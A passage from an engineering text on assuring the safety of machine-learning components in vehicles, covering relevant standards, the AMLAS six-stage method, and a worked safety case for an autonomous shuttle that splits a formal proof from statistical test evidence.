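For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a network that estimates a distance as 15 metres when it is 10. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their data and requirements. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product but leaves the choice of technology to the developer.

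| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | railway software | published in 2023; deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards was 30 October 2026 |
| Amendment to EN 50716 | guidance on machine learning | draft; comment period ended in June 2026, publication expected in April 2027 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | aircraft systems | draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EASA guidance | aviation | first guidance issued for comment in 2021; regulatory proposal followed in November 2025 |
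| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | autonomous products | first published in 2020 |

### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

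1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can measure on a network.
3. Collect suitable data and justify the choice.
4. Train the network and record the decisions.
5. Verify it with data that the developers have not used.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements inside the complete system.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. The template starts with a claim and splits it into smaller claims until each has evidence. It also records the assumptions and the context in which the claims hold.

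The example is a car that has to recognise stop signs. In stage 1, the engineers require it to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of one. In stage 2, they set a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure and require the network to reach it in different kinds of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels they list for these conditions give 1,728 combinations, and stage 3 requires images of every combination that can occur.

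If the 95 per cent figure is an average over all frames, a network could meet it by recognising 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never recognising the twentieth. The car would then drive past one stop sign in 20. The requirement is safe only if missed frames are spread across the signs, so that the car has other chances to see each one.

Stage 5 can include formal verification as well as tests. If it includes formal verification, the template also requires separate arguments that the proved property captures the intended requirement and that the mathematical description matches the network and its surroundings. For the shuttle, these arguments must cover M4's unproved axiom that the verified images cover every image the camera could take within 10 metres of an obstacle.

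AMLAS itself assumes that someone has already given the component the right safety requirements. A refinement proof can help to justify this assumption.

### A combined safety case for the shuttle

The case below uses the weakest contract that makes M3's guard safe: at 10 metres or less, the reading is at most 14.

```
CLAIM   In Northtown, the shuttle hits stationary obstacles
        less often than the authority's limit.

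  A     If every reading meets the contract, there is no collision.
        Evidence: refinement proof from M0

  B     The software, brakes and wheels behave as the machine describes.
        Evidence: proved code or unit tests, integration tests, braking tests

  C     Readings that break the contract are rare enough.
        C1  The test images represent Northtown's lanes.
        C2  The network meets the contract on those images often enough.
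        C3  The tested network is the one in the shuttle.
        Evidence: AMLAS stages 2 to 6

  D     The shuttle runs only in the conditions that C covers.
        Evidence: limits on routes and weather, monitoring in service
```

Branch A identifies the errors the engineers should count, which are readings above 14 within 10 metres of an obstacle. The older standards apply as usual in branch B. If a qualified tool generates the controller's code from a proved B development, the proof can replace unit tests, as it did on line 14. The Event-B proof in branch A does not replace them by itself, because it covers the design, not the code.

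Branch C determines how strong the final claim can be. Suppose the engineers test 300,000 independent images taken within 10 metres of an obstacle and find no reading above 14. With 95 per cent confidence, at most one such reading in 100,000 breaks the contract. If the shuttle takes 360 readings an hour at these distances, the limit on collisions is

360 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0036 per hour,

or one in about 280 hours. This is 36,000 times the SIL 3 limit, even though the proof in branch A is complete. A proved checker would change branch C, since the engineers would then need evidence about the checker and its sensors instead of the network.

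### Is it right to split the argument?

Splitting is useful because it confines the unproved part to one component and specifies exactly what that component has to do. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) cites a similar framework by Burton and colleagues for automated driving, in which safety guarantees hold under defined assumptions. When the engineers retrain the shuttle's network, they have to renew the evidence in branch C, but the proof in branch A still holds. Reviewers can also search for images of nearby obstacles that produce high readings, instead of asking in general whether the network is accurate.

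The objection is that the proof may make the whole safety case look stronger than it is. A reviewer who sees thousands of discharged proof obligations and a controller certified to SIL 4 may give too little attention to C1, which depends on a judgement about photographs. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the proof is wrong and a one in a hundred chance that the images do not represent Northtown. The chance of at least one of these problems is still about one in a hundred, and a perfect proof would barely change it.

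The branches are also less independent than they look in the layout. The guard affects which images the camera takes, so changing the guard means renewing both the proof in branch A and the evidence in branch C.

These are good reasons to be careful with the conclusion, but not to abandon the split. Without separate branches, the argument would rest on the same photographs, and reviewers would find it harder to see how much depended on them. The top-level claim should use the figure that branch C supports, and nobody should describe the shuttle by its controller's SIL. ClearSy applied a similar rule to COPPILOT. If the trial had shown more disturbances than the SIL 3 calculation allowed, the team would have had to redesign the controller, even with every proof obligation discharged.
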